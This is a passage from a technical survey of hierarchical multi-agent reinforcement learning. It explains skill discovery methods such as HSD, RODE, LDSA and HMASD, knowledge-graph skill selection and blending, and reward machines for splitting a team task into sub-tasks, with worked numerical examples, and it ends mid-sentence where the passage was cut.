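The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) credits this use of a neural network to Eysenbach and colleagues, who introduced it for single agents in 2018.

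The expression in the last bracket becomes a bonus for the agent. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator assigns 0.25 to the true label, the bonus is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. If it assigns 0.9, the bonus is ln(0.9/0.25), about 1.28, and if it assigns only 0.05, the bonus is about −1.61. When two labels lead to the same door, the discriminator can assign at most 0.5 to each on average, for a bonus of about 0.69, so the agent gets a larger bonus if the labels lead to different places.

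The bonus doesn't depend on the fires, so a firefighter can get the maximum by going to a different corner of an empty car park for each of four labels.

### Skills for a ball game

Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, combined this kind of bonus with the team's reward. In their method, HSD, a skill is a policy conditioned on a label that stays fixed for a stretch of time, here ten steps. Each agent chooses its own label from its own observations. The upper level learns these choices with QMIX from the team's reward, and the lower level uses independent Q-learning. Its reward for a stretch of behaviour τ is

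$$R_L(z,\tau) = \alpha \sum_{t \in \tau} \gamma^t R_t + (1-\alpha)\, p_\psi(z \mid \tau)$$

where R is the team's reward and p_ψ is the discriminator, which examines the whole stretch instead of a single state. HSD uses the probability itself, so chance performance with four labels earns 0.25 instead of 0. The weight α starts at 1, so the agents first learn to play well. Whenever they win more than 70% of their evaluation games, α falls by 0.01, to a minimum of 0.6. At that minimum, a goal adds 0.6 to the reward, winning the ball back adds 0.06, and perfectly recognisable behaviour adds 0.4.

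The discriminator receives only the agent's own movements and information such as who has the ball, and it uses changes in the observations rather than the observations themselves. It therefore cannot distinguish two skills that consist of standing still in different parts of the field, and these skills receive little reward.

The agents played a simplified three-against-three ball game against a scripted team. With four labels, one skill made most of the steals, another took the most shots, another scored the most goals, and the fourth mainly moved up the field. The agents often chose complementary skills, such as one player defending while two attacked. These behaviours had no separate rewards, although the team's reward included points for goals and for winning or losing the ball.

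HSD learned somewhat faster than QMIX and independent Q-learning, but their final results on the learning curves were within the margin of error of each other. In a separate test of the final policies, QMIX won 55% of its games and lost 23%, while HSD won 46% and lost 39%. HSD did better with unfamiliar teammates. When scripted players replaced two of the three agents, HSD won 52% of its games and QMIX won 45%.

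A variant of HSD without the team's reward did worse than all the other methods. Another variant, with the same hierarchy but two hand-written rewards, one for scoring and one for stealing the ball, did best. Discovering skills saved the designers from writing these rewards, but the discovered skills were less effective.

### Giving each role fewer actions

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, divide the actions instead of rewarding distinct behaviour. A role in their method is a sub-task together with a policy for it, and the sub-task is

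$$g_j = (I_j, A_j, \Omega_j;\; S, P, R, O, \gamma)$$

Here I_j is the set of agents that currently have role j, A_j is the set of actions they may take, and Ω_j is their set of observations. The states S, transition probabilities P, reward R, observation function O and discount γ are those of the whole task.

To find the action sets, RODE first trains a network that represents each action as a vector of 20 numbers. A predictor is trained to estimate the agent's next observation and the team's reward from this vector, the current observation and the other agents' actions. Actions with similar effects end up with similar vectors. After 50,000 steps, RODE groups the vectors with k-means clustering, and each group becomes the action set of one role. Actions that fit no group are added to every set. The sets then stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts two million steps.

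On the corridor map of SMAC, six units face 24 identical enemies, and each unit has 30 actions: four moves, stopping, doing nothing and attacking any one of the enemies. RODE found three groups of actions, each defining a role: moving north or east (towards the enemy), moving south or west (away from it) and attacking. The six units have 30⁶ = 729 million joint actions, but only 3⁶ = 729 joint choices of role.

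Each agent chooses a role from its own history, every five steps on most maps. The value of a role is the dot product of two vectors, one summarising the agent's history and the other the average of the role's action vectors:

$$Q(\tau_i, \rho_j) = z_{\tau_i}^{\top} z_{\rho_j}, \qquad z_{\rho_j} = \frac{1}{|A_j|} \sum_{a \in A_j} z_a$$

A QMIX-style mixing network trains these choices on the team's reward, and a second one trains the role policies.

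Wang and colleagues tested RODE on all 14 SMAC maps with eight random seeds. It had the best median win rate on ten of them, including all nine hard and very hard maps, but it usually needed more experience on the easy maps. Small action sets seem to help mainly with exploration. A unit that can only move north or east for five steps gets much further than one that tries all its actions at random. On the corridor map, the units learned to go to the edges first, where the enemy could not surround them.

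Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method on three of the hardest maps:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Action sets kept, action vectors removed from the policies | close to full RODE |
| Random action sets | no better than QMIX |
| All actions allowed in every role, no action vectors | about the same as QMIX |

The last version still has two levels and a learned choice of roles, so the hierarchy alone contributed little and the gain came from grouping actions by their effects. Well-tuned flat methods such as MAPPO have since mastered the corridor map too.

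RODE also had some help from its designers, who set the number of action groups to two for a single enemy, three for several enemies of one type and five for mixed enemies. The code also contains hand-written rules that keep movement actions available to some roles, since attack actions are of little use to a unit that cannot move into range. When Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed these rules in *LDSA*, RODE failed to learn efficient policies.

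### Grouping agents instead of actions

In LDSA, every sub-task allows every action. A sub-task φ_i consists of a learned vector x_i, a policy and a decision problem, which in RODE's notation is

$$G_i = (I_i, A, \Omega;\; S, P, R, O, \gamma)$$

Sub-tasks differ only in their set of agents, I_i. One network produces a vector for each sub-task, and another turns that vector into the last layer of the sub-task's policy, so different vectors give different policies. Agents in the same sub-task share one policy and train it together.

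At every step, a network compresses each agent's history into a vector h_a. As in ALMA, the agent's score for each sub-task is the dot product of h_a and that sub-task's vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p.

An agent that has mostly been attacking tends to join others with a similar history. Each agent chooses its own sub-task without a central allocator. During training it samples from its probabilities over the sub-tasks, and afterwards it takes the most probable one.

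Two extra terms in the training loss keep the assignment useful. The first rewards large distances between the sub-task vectors, since identical sub-tasks would make the split pointless. The second penalises abrupt changes between one step and the next:

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid h_a) \,\|\, p_{t+1}(\cdot \mid h_a)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a firefighter's probabilities for two sub-tasks are 73% and 27% at one step and 27% and 73% at the next. The penalty for this change is 0.46, and it would be zero if the probabilities stayed the same. Without the penalty, an agent may switch back and forth between sub-tasks, so a single attempt at a fire trains two policies and gives neither a complete example.

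LDSA's median win rate, averaged over the 14 SMAC maps, was about seven percentage points above that of the best baseline. The baselines were QMIX, RODE without its rules and an earlier role-based method called ROMA. On three very hard maps the lead was at least 15 points, while on easy maps LDSA did about as well as QMIX. Enlarging QMIX to match LDSA's parameter count did not improve it, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. Choosing sub-tasks at random made LDSA much worse, and removing both extra loss terms made it worse than QMIX. The distance term mattered more than the penalty on switching.

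The sub-tasks themselves are less clear-cut. Of LDSA's four sub-tasks in one recorded battle on the corridor map, one held the units that had already died. Two others had nearly the same purpose, concentrating fire on an enemy, and units chose between them mainly by how much health they had left. The sub-task for dead units is not a battle tactic, but Yang and colleagues argue that it is useful because it keeps those units from disturbing the training of the others.

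### Team skills and individual skills

In HSD, RODE and LDSA, each agent chooses its own skill. Two firefighters who stand together and see the same thing may therefore choose the same skill and leave another fire burning. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a central allocator that chooses a skill for the whole team, Z, and one for each agent, z¹ to zⁿ. The allocator, a transformer network, reads the state and all observations and chooses Z first, then z¹ given Z, then z² given Z and z¹, and so on, so each choice can complement the earlier ones. It repeats this every 10 to 50 steps, depending on the task, and the team still needs the allocator after training.

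The method, HMASD, has one discriminator that tries to recover the team skill from the state and another that tries to recover each agent's skill from its observation and the team skill. Agent i receives

$$r^i = \lambda_e\, r + \lambda_D \ln q_D(Z \mid s) + \lambda_d \ln q_d(z^i \mid o^i, Z)$$

where r is the team's reward and the λs are weights. A team skill is therefore a pattern of joint behaviour that the state gives away, and an individual skill is one agent's recognisable contribution to it.

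In a small test game, Alice and Bob have to collect two diamonds on an 8-by-8 grid. A player can take a diamond only while the other stands on a button of the same colour, and the team earns nothing until it has both diamonds. Yang and colleagues set λ_e to 0 here, so the lower level learned from the discriminators alone. The two team skills became "collect the blue diamond" and "collect the red diamond", and each of the four individual skills took a player to a different diamond or button. The skills kept the same meaning from different starting positions. HMASD solved the game more often than MAPPO and two other baselines.

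The harder tests were three small SMAC maps, where the team earns 1 for winning and nothing otherwise, and three layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. On the SMAC maps, MAPPO and a transformer-based flat method learned nothing, and MASER, which draws its goals from past experience, learned on only one map. HMASD outperformed them on all three maps and also did best in Overcooked. In these tests λ_e was 100 and the discriminator terms had weights of 1 or less, so a single win outweighed all the bonuses for being recognisable. But when rewards are this rare, an agent needs some reason to try different things before the first win, and without the bonuses HMASD failed on most of the tasks.

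On the SMAC maps, runs that found a useful skill soon won almost every battle, and the others ended with a win rate of zero. Across all seven tasks, 26 of 35 runs learned something meaningful.

### How discovery goes wrong

**Collapse.** If every skill is trained only on the team's reward, one skill that does fairly well early on gets more practice, improves further and may end up running for whole episodes, leaving the others unused. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this for agents that work with a partner. A mutual-information bonus discourages collapse because identical skills don't receive it, and the distance term in LDSA has a similar purpose. But two sub-tasks with very different vectors can still do the same job, as the two for concentrating fire did.

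The bonus for being recognisable can reward differences that do not help the team. Since H(Z) is fixed, an agent can reach the maximum with small, repeatable variations in its own movement that have nothing to do with its partner. This is why the partner-aware method ties skills to what the partner does. Yang and colleagues examined 50 individual skills that HMASD had learned on SMAC over 15 runs and found only 12 useful, an average of less than one per run. On a map with three units on each side, one skill spread the units into an arc and concentrated their fire, which won the battle. Another explored a corner with no enemies in it. A third approached the enemy but attacked too late.

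More skills raise the chance that one is useful, but they also give the upper level more combinations to choose from. Three agents have 64 joint choices with four skills each and 512 with eight. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) examines five skill-discovery methods that use mutual information and finds that each gets its useful behaviour from a source other than mutual information, such as recorded human motion or a task reward. Mutual information then sorts this behaviour into separate skills. HSD fits this pattern, since it did worst without the team's reward. The Alice and Bob game is an exception, probably because its small grid has few places to go and many of them matter.

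*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop agents duplicating each other's choices, as when two drones start with similar observations, take the same role and fly to the same fire. It rewards mutual information between an agent's role and its future behaviour. Two learned models predict the agent's next observation, one with the role as an input and one without, and the agent gets a bonus when the role improves the prediction. Other terms reward roles for leading to different actions. R3DM won up to 20% more often than earlier methods on the harder SMAC and SMACv2 maps, but on two of the SMACv2 maps with five units a side its win rate only matched that of ACORM, the role-based method it extends. The models predict just one step ahead because errors built up over longer predictions and made training worse. They also leave out other agents' actions, so a drone's bonus doesn't account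 for whether another drone is already at the fire.

Most of these methods prevent constant switching by keeping each assignment for a fixed number of steps, and their performance depends on that number. HSD did better with 10 or 20 steps than with 5, RODE usually worked with 5 or 7, and HMASD did poorly when the interval was too short or too long. LDSA allows a change at every step and relies on its penalty to limit switching. Methods that regroup agents can be equally sensitive to how often they do so. ACORM normally sorts agents into roles again at every step. When *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) let it do so only once, to save computation, its performance collapsed on nearly all SMAC maps, so its roles apparently had no lasting meaning.

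**A number set by hand.** Every method here needs to know in advance how many labels to use:

| Method | Number of labels | Who assigns them |
|---|---|---|
| HSD | 4 or 8 | each agent, every 10 steps |
| RODE | 2, 3 or 5, by type of enemy | each agent, every 5 steps on most maps |
| LDSA | 4 | each agent, every step |
| HMASD | 2–3 for the team, 2–5 per agent | central allocator, every 10–50 steps |

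The number of sub-tasks matters more for some methods than for others. LDSA beat QMIX on the corridor map with two sub-tasks, and gained little from more than four. R3DM reached about the same final result on one map with anything from two to eight roles, although it learned fastest with three. HMASD's performance varied greatly with the number of both kinds of skill. Zhu and colleagues group actions as RODE does, but learn the action vectors with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover data from noise. Their method improved as the number of sub-tasks rose from three to five, and they still treat the number as a setting to tune.

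### A sub-task or a shared label?

RODE and LDSA do not discover sub-MDPs in the strict sense. Both keep the full set of states and the team's reward in their definitions, and neither defines exit states. A role in RODE ends after five steps, whatever the agent has achieved. The "attack" role is a list of permitted actions, so a unit cannot complete it the way firefighter 4 completes "put out the west fire".

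In LDSA, the sub-task label mainly determines which agents share a policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sub-task vectors may be abstract and essentially group agents with similar abilities. Such grouping can be valuable even without sub-tasks in the strict sense. Agents that all share one policy tend to behave alike, while giving each agent its own policy leaves each policy with less experience to learn from. Using a few shared policies is a compromise, and the random-assignment test shows that it matters which agents share.

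HSD and HMASD come closer to discovering sub-tasks, because each label has its own reward. If the discriminator is fixed, going where label 3 is easy to recognise is a well-defined decision problem. But the discriminator keeps changing during training, and the reward for label 3 depends on what the other labels do. If label 2 starts to lead to the west door, the west door becomes less rewarding for label 3. The problem also covers the whole state space and ends after a fixed time, so it still lacks the boundaries of a sub-MDP.

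Some of the learned behaviours nevertheless solve a recognisable part of the task. "Go to the blue button" has a clear end and worked from several starting positions, and a designer might well have listed it as a sub-task. The useful skill on the three-unit map, by contrast, is a policy for the entire task. When Yang and colleagues gave it to all three units for the whole battle, the units won. The upper level therefore had nothing to combine and only needed to avoid the other two skills. Similarly, in the successful Overcooked runs, every skill performed well on its own.

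Whether a label stands for a sub-task or only for a group of agents may not matter if the team trains and runs on one task, but it matters when someone wants to reuse one team's skill in another. "Go to the blue button" can be tested on its own by starting an agent somewhere else and seeing whether it arrives, whereas LDSA's sub-task for units with little health can be judged only by whether the whole team wins.

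## How does a skill graph choose among learned skills?

A team that trains for many situations builds up a library of policies, and the upper level has to pick the right one. A skill graph links each skill to the environment and task it belongs to. When the team faces a new situation, the graph compares a description of it with the stored descriptions and returns the skills that match best. The whole team gets the same skill, whereas ALMA's allocator decides which agent pursues which goal.

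Skill graphs are based on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France". *KSG* (2022) describes a knowledge graph that also contains agents, environments and learned policies. *Unlock Reliable Skill Inference for Quadruped Adaptive Behavior by Skill Graph* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a graph of 320 skills, including walking, jumping and rolling, for a single four-legged robot. *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same method to teams.

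### Environments, tasks and skills

Zhu and colleagues simulate disc-shaped robots in a square arena and give them two unrelated kinds of task. In flocking, a group moves together, and the reward penalises robots that are too close, too far apart or heading in different directions. In fighting, two groups try to eliminate each other. A robot damages an enemy by getting behind it, heading towards it and coming within a set attack radius.

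A short list of numbers describes each environment and task. The environment (1, 6) has fixed walls and sides of 6 metres. In (0, 6), a robot that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side. The flocking task (1, 0, 0.4, 3) has a top speed of 1 metre per second, a minimum speed of 0, a spacing of 0.4 metres between neighbours and a perception radius of 3 metres. Combining eight flocking tasks and eight fighting tasks with two environments gives 32 skills.

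The lower level learns with 50 robots on each side, using a version of MADDPG, an actor-critic method for teams. The critic in MADDPG normally takes in every agent's information, but Zhu and colleagues give it only one robot's observation and action, so its input does not grow with the team.

### From a description to a score

The graph holds two kinds of triple, (environment, environment-to-skill, skill) and (task, task-to-skill, skill). Two small encoder networks turn descriptions of environments and tasks into vectors of 96 numbers, and each skill has its own learned vector. In this technique, called knowledge-graph embedding, a triple counts as plausible if its relation maps the first vector close to the last.

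The simplest version, TransE, represents a relation as an arrow r, so that following the arrow from an environment e should lead to a skill s, or e + r ≈ s. But sixteen skills share the environment with fixed walls. If the model fitted perfectly, all sixteen would lie at the same point, and the graph could not tell flocking from fighting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, solved this problem for encyclopaedic databases with a model called TransH. Each relation has its own hyperplane, a flat surface, and the model compares only the projections onto it. Zhu and colleagues turn the distance between the projections into a score between 0 and 1:

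$$\mathbb{S} = \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\|(h - w_r^{\top}h\,w_r) + d_r - (s - w_r^{\top}s\,w_r)\|\big)$$

Here h is the environment or task vector, and s is the skill vector. The unit vector w_r is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so subtracting the terms with w_r leaves the projections of h and s onto the hyperplane. d_r is the arrow on the hyperplane, and λ is a constant, which Zhu and colleagues set to 3.

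Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, and the environment relation ignored the first while the task relation ignored the second. If the fixed-wall environment has 0.3 as its second coordinate and the arrow adds 0.2, every skill for fixed walls should have 0.5 there. All sixteen can do so and still differ in the first coordinate. If flocking at 0.4 metres similarly leads to 0.2 in the first coordinate, the ideal position for that skill is (0.2, 0.5). A skill that ends up at (0.204, 0.506) is at a distance d₁ = 0.004 for the task and d₂ = 0.006 for the environment. The overall score is the product of the two:

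$$e^{-3d_1}\,e^{-3d_2} = e^{-3(d_1+d_2)} = e^{-0.03} \approx 0.97$$

Because the scores multiply, a skill that suits the task but not the environment gets a low score. When Zhang and colleagues used TransE for their four-legged robot, the skill vectors separated by task but not by environment, whereas with TransH they separated by both.

### Training the scores

Training adjusts the encoders and the vectors to minimise a loss with three parts:

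$$\mathcal{L} = (\mathbb{S}_{\text{positive}} - 1)^2 + (\mathbb{S}_{\text{negative}})^2 + \max(0,\ \mathbb{S}_{\text{soft}} - 1 + \delta)$$

Positive examples pair a skill with its own environment or task and should score 1. Negative examples are malformed triples, such as an environment linked to another environment, and should score 0. Soft examples pair a skill with a different environment or task. For these, δ measures how far the two descriptions differ, and the loss applies only if the score exceeds 1 − δ. Zhang and colleagues added soft examples, which Wang and colleagues had not used to train TransH, so that physical knowledge, such as how slippery two surfaces are, would shape the scores for unfamiliar situations.

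For environments, δ is a weighted average in which the type of wall counts for 0.95 and the side length for 0.05. A skill for fixed walls should not score above 0.05 in an arena without walls, but can score up to 0.95 in an arena with walls one metre longer. For flocking tasks, Zhu and colleagues list a weight of 3 for the perception radius and 0 for everything else, including the spacing. The soft term therefore doesn't limit the score of a skill with 0.8-metre spacing when the team needs 0.4 metres. How fast the score falls as the spacing changes depends on how the encoder interpolates between the spacings in the library.

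### Reuse, blend or train further

What the team does next depends on two thresholds. With λ = 3, each score corresponds to a sum of distances:

| Best score | d₁ + d₂ | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | below 0.017 | uses the best skill unchanged |
| above 0.85, up to 0.95 | 0.017 to 0.054 | blends the skills that score in this range |
| 0.85 or below | 0.054 or more | trains the best skill further |

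To blend skills, each robot rescales the scores of the eligible skills to sum to 1, computes the action each skill would take, and adds up the actions weighted by these scores. Zhang and colleagues used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7 with the same constant, so they accepted about twice the distance before blending or retraining.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the graph in a three-stage scenario, in which two groups of 50 robots move along set paths in an arena with fixed walls. In the first stage, the robots flock at a spacing of 0.4 metres. The library contains exactly this combination, and the matching skill gets a score of 0.97. When a robot comes within perception range of the other group's centre, a hand-written rule changes the task description to fighting, and the graph again returns the exact match. Once one group eliminates the other, the winners must flock at 0.6 metres. No skill in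 the library has this spacing, so the robots blend the skills for 0.4 and 0.8 metres.

Two other requests fell below the lower threshold: flocking at 1 metre, and fighting with an attack radius of 0.8 metres, twice the largest in the library. In both cases the team started from the closest skill and trained it further. For flocking, Zhu and colleagues report that this took less training time than starting from scratch.

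They also ran the three stages with six physical robots in a 5-by-5-metre area, where a motion-capture system tracked their positions. The library now had spacings of 0.7 and 1.3 metres. Both teams flocked at 0.7 metres, then the green team won the fight and flocked at 1 metre by blending two skills. This shows that the method can run on real hardware, but a single demonstration does not give a success rate.

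### Comparison with a learned upper level

Zhu and colleagues compared the graph with a hierarchy that uses MAPPO on both levels. Its upper level observes the relative position of the two groups' centres and the number of robots in each, and picks a skill from a list. It gets a reward of −1 whenever its choice differs from the one the designers expected. This is how often it chose correctly:

| Test condition | 2 skills | 12 skills |
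|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 10% more robots | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| 10% fewer robots | 93.9% | 86.8% |
| Leaders 40% faster | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| Leaders 40% slower | 95.1% | 92.1% |

The leaders are a few robots with fixed movements that keep a flock together. Accuracy fell as the list of skills grew, and the lowest result was 86.8%. Under the training conditions, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points between 2 and 12 skills, less than the spread of about 7 points that Zhu and colleagues report for each figure.

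Zhu and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the graph, but their comparison with MAPPO does not show that the graph makes better decisions. The graph receives a description of the current task, and a hand-written rule signals when the task changes, while MAPPO has to infer the stage from positions and counts. A lookup table from the 32 descriptions to their skills would also be right every time in the first two stages. In the third, no skill matches exactly, and the graph succeeds because Zhu and colleagues count its highest-scoring skills as the right choice.

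The robustness tests have the same flaw. Changing the number of robots changes MAPPO's observations but not the graph's input, so the graph's output cannot change. A fairer test would also give MAPPO the task description, or make the graph work from positions and counts. Another useful test would compare the graph with a simple rule that picks the skill with the most similar description. Zhang and colleagues did this for their robot and found that the graph separated suitable from unsuitable skills more clearly than the rule did.

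Other methods can supply the missing description. In one of Zhang and colleagues' outdoor tests, a vision-language model used images from the robot's camera to classify the ground ahead and estimate its friction, roughness and slope. The robot then switched from a skill for flat ground to one for stairs. *TACTIC*, a method for teams, uses a separately trained network to predict the kind of task from the agents' trajectories, and each agent's policy takes the prediction as an input.

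Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the graph trains independently of the skills. But a score then depends only on descriptions, so the policy for flocking at 0.4 metres would still score 0.97 even if it had learned nothing. They also concede that the graph cannot transfer knowledge to a completely new situation. All scores are then low, and the team has to learn a new skill from scratch. The graph can hold unrelated tasks such as flocking and fighting, but practice at one does not help with the other.

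### When does blending work?

Blending suits flocking because the actions are forces. Suppose each skill pushes and pulls neighbouring robots like a spring with its own resting length. Averaging a 0.4-metre spring and a 0.8-metre spring of equal stiffness gives a resting length of 0.6 metres, the spacing the third stage needs. If the 0.8-metre spring is three times as stiff, the robots settle 0.7 metres apart instead. The trained policies are networks rather than springs, and Zhu and colleagues do not report the measured spacing in the blended stage.

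Their weights can also vary only slightly, because only skills that score between 0.85 and 0.95 take part. With two skills, each weight lies between 47% and 53%, so the blend is close to a plain average whatever the team needs. To get a spacing of 0.5 metres from skills for 0.4 and 0.8 metres, equally stiff springs would have to be mixed 75% to 25%, but the rule would produce a spacing of about 0.6 metres. Both blended spacings in the experiments, 0.6 metres between 0.4 and 0.8 and 1 metre between 0.7 and 1.3, lie exactly halfway between two skills, where a plain average works best.

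Zhang and colleagues used the scores only as starting values for the skills' weights. They then tested different weights on the robot, using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs few trials, to look for those with the highest return. The search also tuned a constant added to the action. To learn to jump in a circle, the robot combined jumping in place, to the left and backwards. The weights settled within dozens of trials, and the combined skill performed about as well as a new policy trained from scratch. On steeper slopes, the search gave the standing skill less weight. Zhu and colleagues skipped this tuning.

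Even tuned weights can fail when skills pursue the same goal in different ways. If one skill steers left around a pillar and another steers right, their average drives straight into it. Two controllers that each work on their own can also be unstable when averaged. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives a counterexample in which the controllers should bring a state of three numbers to zero. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the first controller moves the state to (0, 1, 0) and then to zero. The second moves it to (0, 0, 1) and then to zero. Their average moves it to (0, 0.5, 0.5) and then to (5, 0, 0), and after ten steps the first number is 3,125. The first controller multiplies the third number by ten, which is harmless while that number is zero, but the second controller makes it nonzero.

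Robots can avoid the pillar by combining evaluations of actions instead of the actions themselves. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a navigation system in which each behaviour votes for or against every possible action and an arbiter picks the one with the most support. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), the robot averages the skills' learned Q-functions. If the first skill's Q-values are 5 for left, −10 for straight ahead and 3 for right, and the second's are 2, −10 and 5, the averages are 3.5, −10 and 4, so the robot goes right. The paper also derives a bound on the combined policy's error, which suggests that skills are easier to combine if their policies have high entropy.

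Combining Q-functions would not give the flock its new spacing, though, because the method is meant to maximise the combined reward. Zhu and colleagues' flocking reward deducts 15 points per metre when robots are too close, but at most 2.5 when they are too far apart. Increasing the distance between 0.4 and 0.8 metres therefore raises the average of the two rewards, and the robots would settle near 0.8.

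### Graphs of states, agents and strategies

Other methods also use graphs to organise skills, but with different things as nodes. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, work with one agent and a graph whose nodes are the states of the environment. Two states are linked if one action leads from the first to the second. Clusters of closely linked states become the regions between which the skills move the agent. To find clusters, Evans and Şimşek look for a division with high modularity:

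$$\sum_i \left(e_{ii} - \rho\, a_i^2\right)$$

Here e_ii is the share of all links that lie inside cluster i, a_i is the share with at least one end in it, and ρ controls the size of the clusters. For example, two rooms of four squares each might have four links inside each room and one through the door. If ρ is 1, making each room a cluster gives 2 × (4/9 − (5/9)²) ≈ 0.27, and making the whole building one cluster gives 0. If ρ is 0.05, the values are 0.86 and 0.95, so a single cluster is better.

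The Louvain algorithm starts with each state in its own cluster and moves states between neighbouring clusters as long as modularity rises. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process, adding a level each round. In a building with several rooms, this produced four levels. The third matched the rooms, the fourth joined two of them, and the lower two divided them into smaller areas. A skill at any level takes the agent from one cluster to a neighbouring one, using the skills of the level below. Like the sub-tasks built from blocks of states and their exits, each skill has a clear start and end, but nobody has to define the clusters by hand. In a taxi game, the algorithm produced the skill of driving to the passenger and picking them up.

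In five of six test environments, agents with these nested skills learned clearly faster than agents with skills from other graph-based methods. They also learned faster than agents whose skills covered the same routes but called single actions directly. The exception was Towers of Hanoi, where no set of skills helped much. The agents had the complete graph from the start, but one that built its graph while exploring did only slightly worse in the rooms. Teams are harder because the graph would need a node for every combination of the agents' positions. Four firefighters on a 16-by-16 grid have about 4.3 billion combinations, while the largest graph that Evans and Şimşek clustered had about a million states.

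Graphs of agents and sub-tasks are used to assign agents to sub-tasks. Li and colleagues' method for football and firefighting links each agent to every active sub-task and to nearby agents, and links sub-tasks that can run in parallel. It rebuilds the graph at every step, adding a node when a fire starts and removing it when the fire goes out. A network learns how much weight to give each link, and the allocator uses the combined information to choose each agent's sub-task. The method performed worse when all links had equal weight. Like HiMPPO's changing graph of managers and workers, this graph represents the current situation and does not store skills for later use.

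Zhu and colleagues' graph has no links between skills, so it cannot represent that one skill has to come before another. *SkillGraph* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such links for agents based on language models, whose skills are short written strategies. For a task such as heating food and putting it on a table, the graph returns the relevant skills in the order the agent needs them. The system also records how often each skill leads to success, and it retires any skill that has been used at least 20 times and failed in more than 85% of those uses.

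## Can sub-tasks be derived from a written task specification?

A finite automaton can record the order in which events must happen, which Zhu and colleagues' skill graph cannot. It is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each state is a stage of the task and each arrow is an event that moves the team to another stage. If a designer writes the team's task in this form, an algorithm can derive the sub-tasks from the arrows, so nobody has to list them by hand and the team does not have to discover them.

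### Recording progress

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a grid game for three agents. Agent 1 has to reach a goal behind a red barrier, which opens only while agents 2 and 3 stand on the red button together. A yellow barrier blocks agent 2 and a green one blocks agent 3. Agent 1 must first press the yellow button so that agent 2 can cross and press the green one. Agent 3 can then join agent 2 on the red button, and agent 1 can walk to the goal.

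The designer writes this task as a reward machine, an automaton that also gives out rewards:

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U, u_I, \Sigma, \delta, \sigma \rangle$$

U is the set of states, u_I the initial state and Σ the set of events, such as "yellow button pressed". The function δ gives the next state for each event, and σ gives the reward for each transition. In this game the reward is 1 for the transition that completes the task and 0 for all others. A labelling function connects the machine to the game by mapping the agents' positions to the events that are happening.

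The reward for reaching the goal depends on what happened earlier, so the agents' positions alone do not satisfy the Markov property. Adding the machine's state to the observation restores it. An agent can then learn one Q-function for each state of the machine. After every step, the algorithm also computes the reward and next state that would have followed from each of the other machine states, so a single step updates all the Q-functions.

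### One machine per agent

A single learner controlling all three agents would have to store about two billion values. Neary and colleagues instead give each agent a smaller machine. For each agent, the designer chooses a local event set, made up of the events that the agent causes or needs to know about. For agent 1, these are the yellow button, the red button and the goal. An algorithm then merges any states connected only by events outside this set, since agent 1 cannot tell them apart. The team's machine has eight states and agent 1's has four: press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal, and finished.

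The local machines must together describe the original task. To check this, an algorithm builds their parallel composition, a single machine that tracks the states of all the local machines at once. An event shared by several local machines moves all of them. The algorithm then tests whether the composition is bisimilar to the team's machine, meaning that each can match every sequence of transitions and rewards in the other. If it is, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when it completes every agent's local task.

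*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) gives a task that fails this test. Agent 1 must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door to be unlocked and then switches on a generator. If the generator starts before the pipe is closed, the team fails permanently. Agent 2 is told about the door but not the pipe, so its machine merges the state "door open, pipe leaking" with "door open, pipe closed", and therefore also merges failure with success. If agent 1 unlocks the door, agent 2 starts the generator, and agent 1 then closes the pipe, both local machines end in a success state although the team has failed.

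The team could still solve this task without further messages, because agent 1 only has to close the pipe before unlocking the door. The split fails the test anyway, because the test covers every order of events. Corazza and colleagues relax the test by adding knowledge about which events can follow which in the environment, and they prove that any split that passes the original test also passes theirs.

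Once a split passes, each agent trains alone in the grid. When it reaches a shared event that requires a teammate, the simulator supplies the event with a probability of 0.3. Agent 1 can thus practise walking to the goal before agents 2 and 3 have learned to find the red button. Training alone also avoids non-stationarity, because there are no teammates whose policies could change. After training, agents need to communicate only to confirm shared events. The method assumes that agents do not affect one another's movements, which rules out narrow corridors.

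In a game where ten agents meet at one point and then go to separate goals, the reward-machine method quickly learned a good team policy. Neither independent Q-learning nor hierarchical independent Q-learning learned one in the available time. With only two agents, the hierarchical method did slightly better than the reward-machine method. In the buttons game, the hierarchical method needed 20 more steps than the reward-machine method, probably because its fixed list of options excluded the best route.

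Neary and colleagues also bound the team's chance of success. If V_i is the probability that agent i completes its local task while the whole team acts, and there are N agents, the probability V that the team succeeds satisfies

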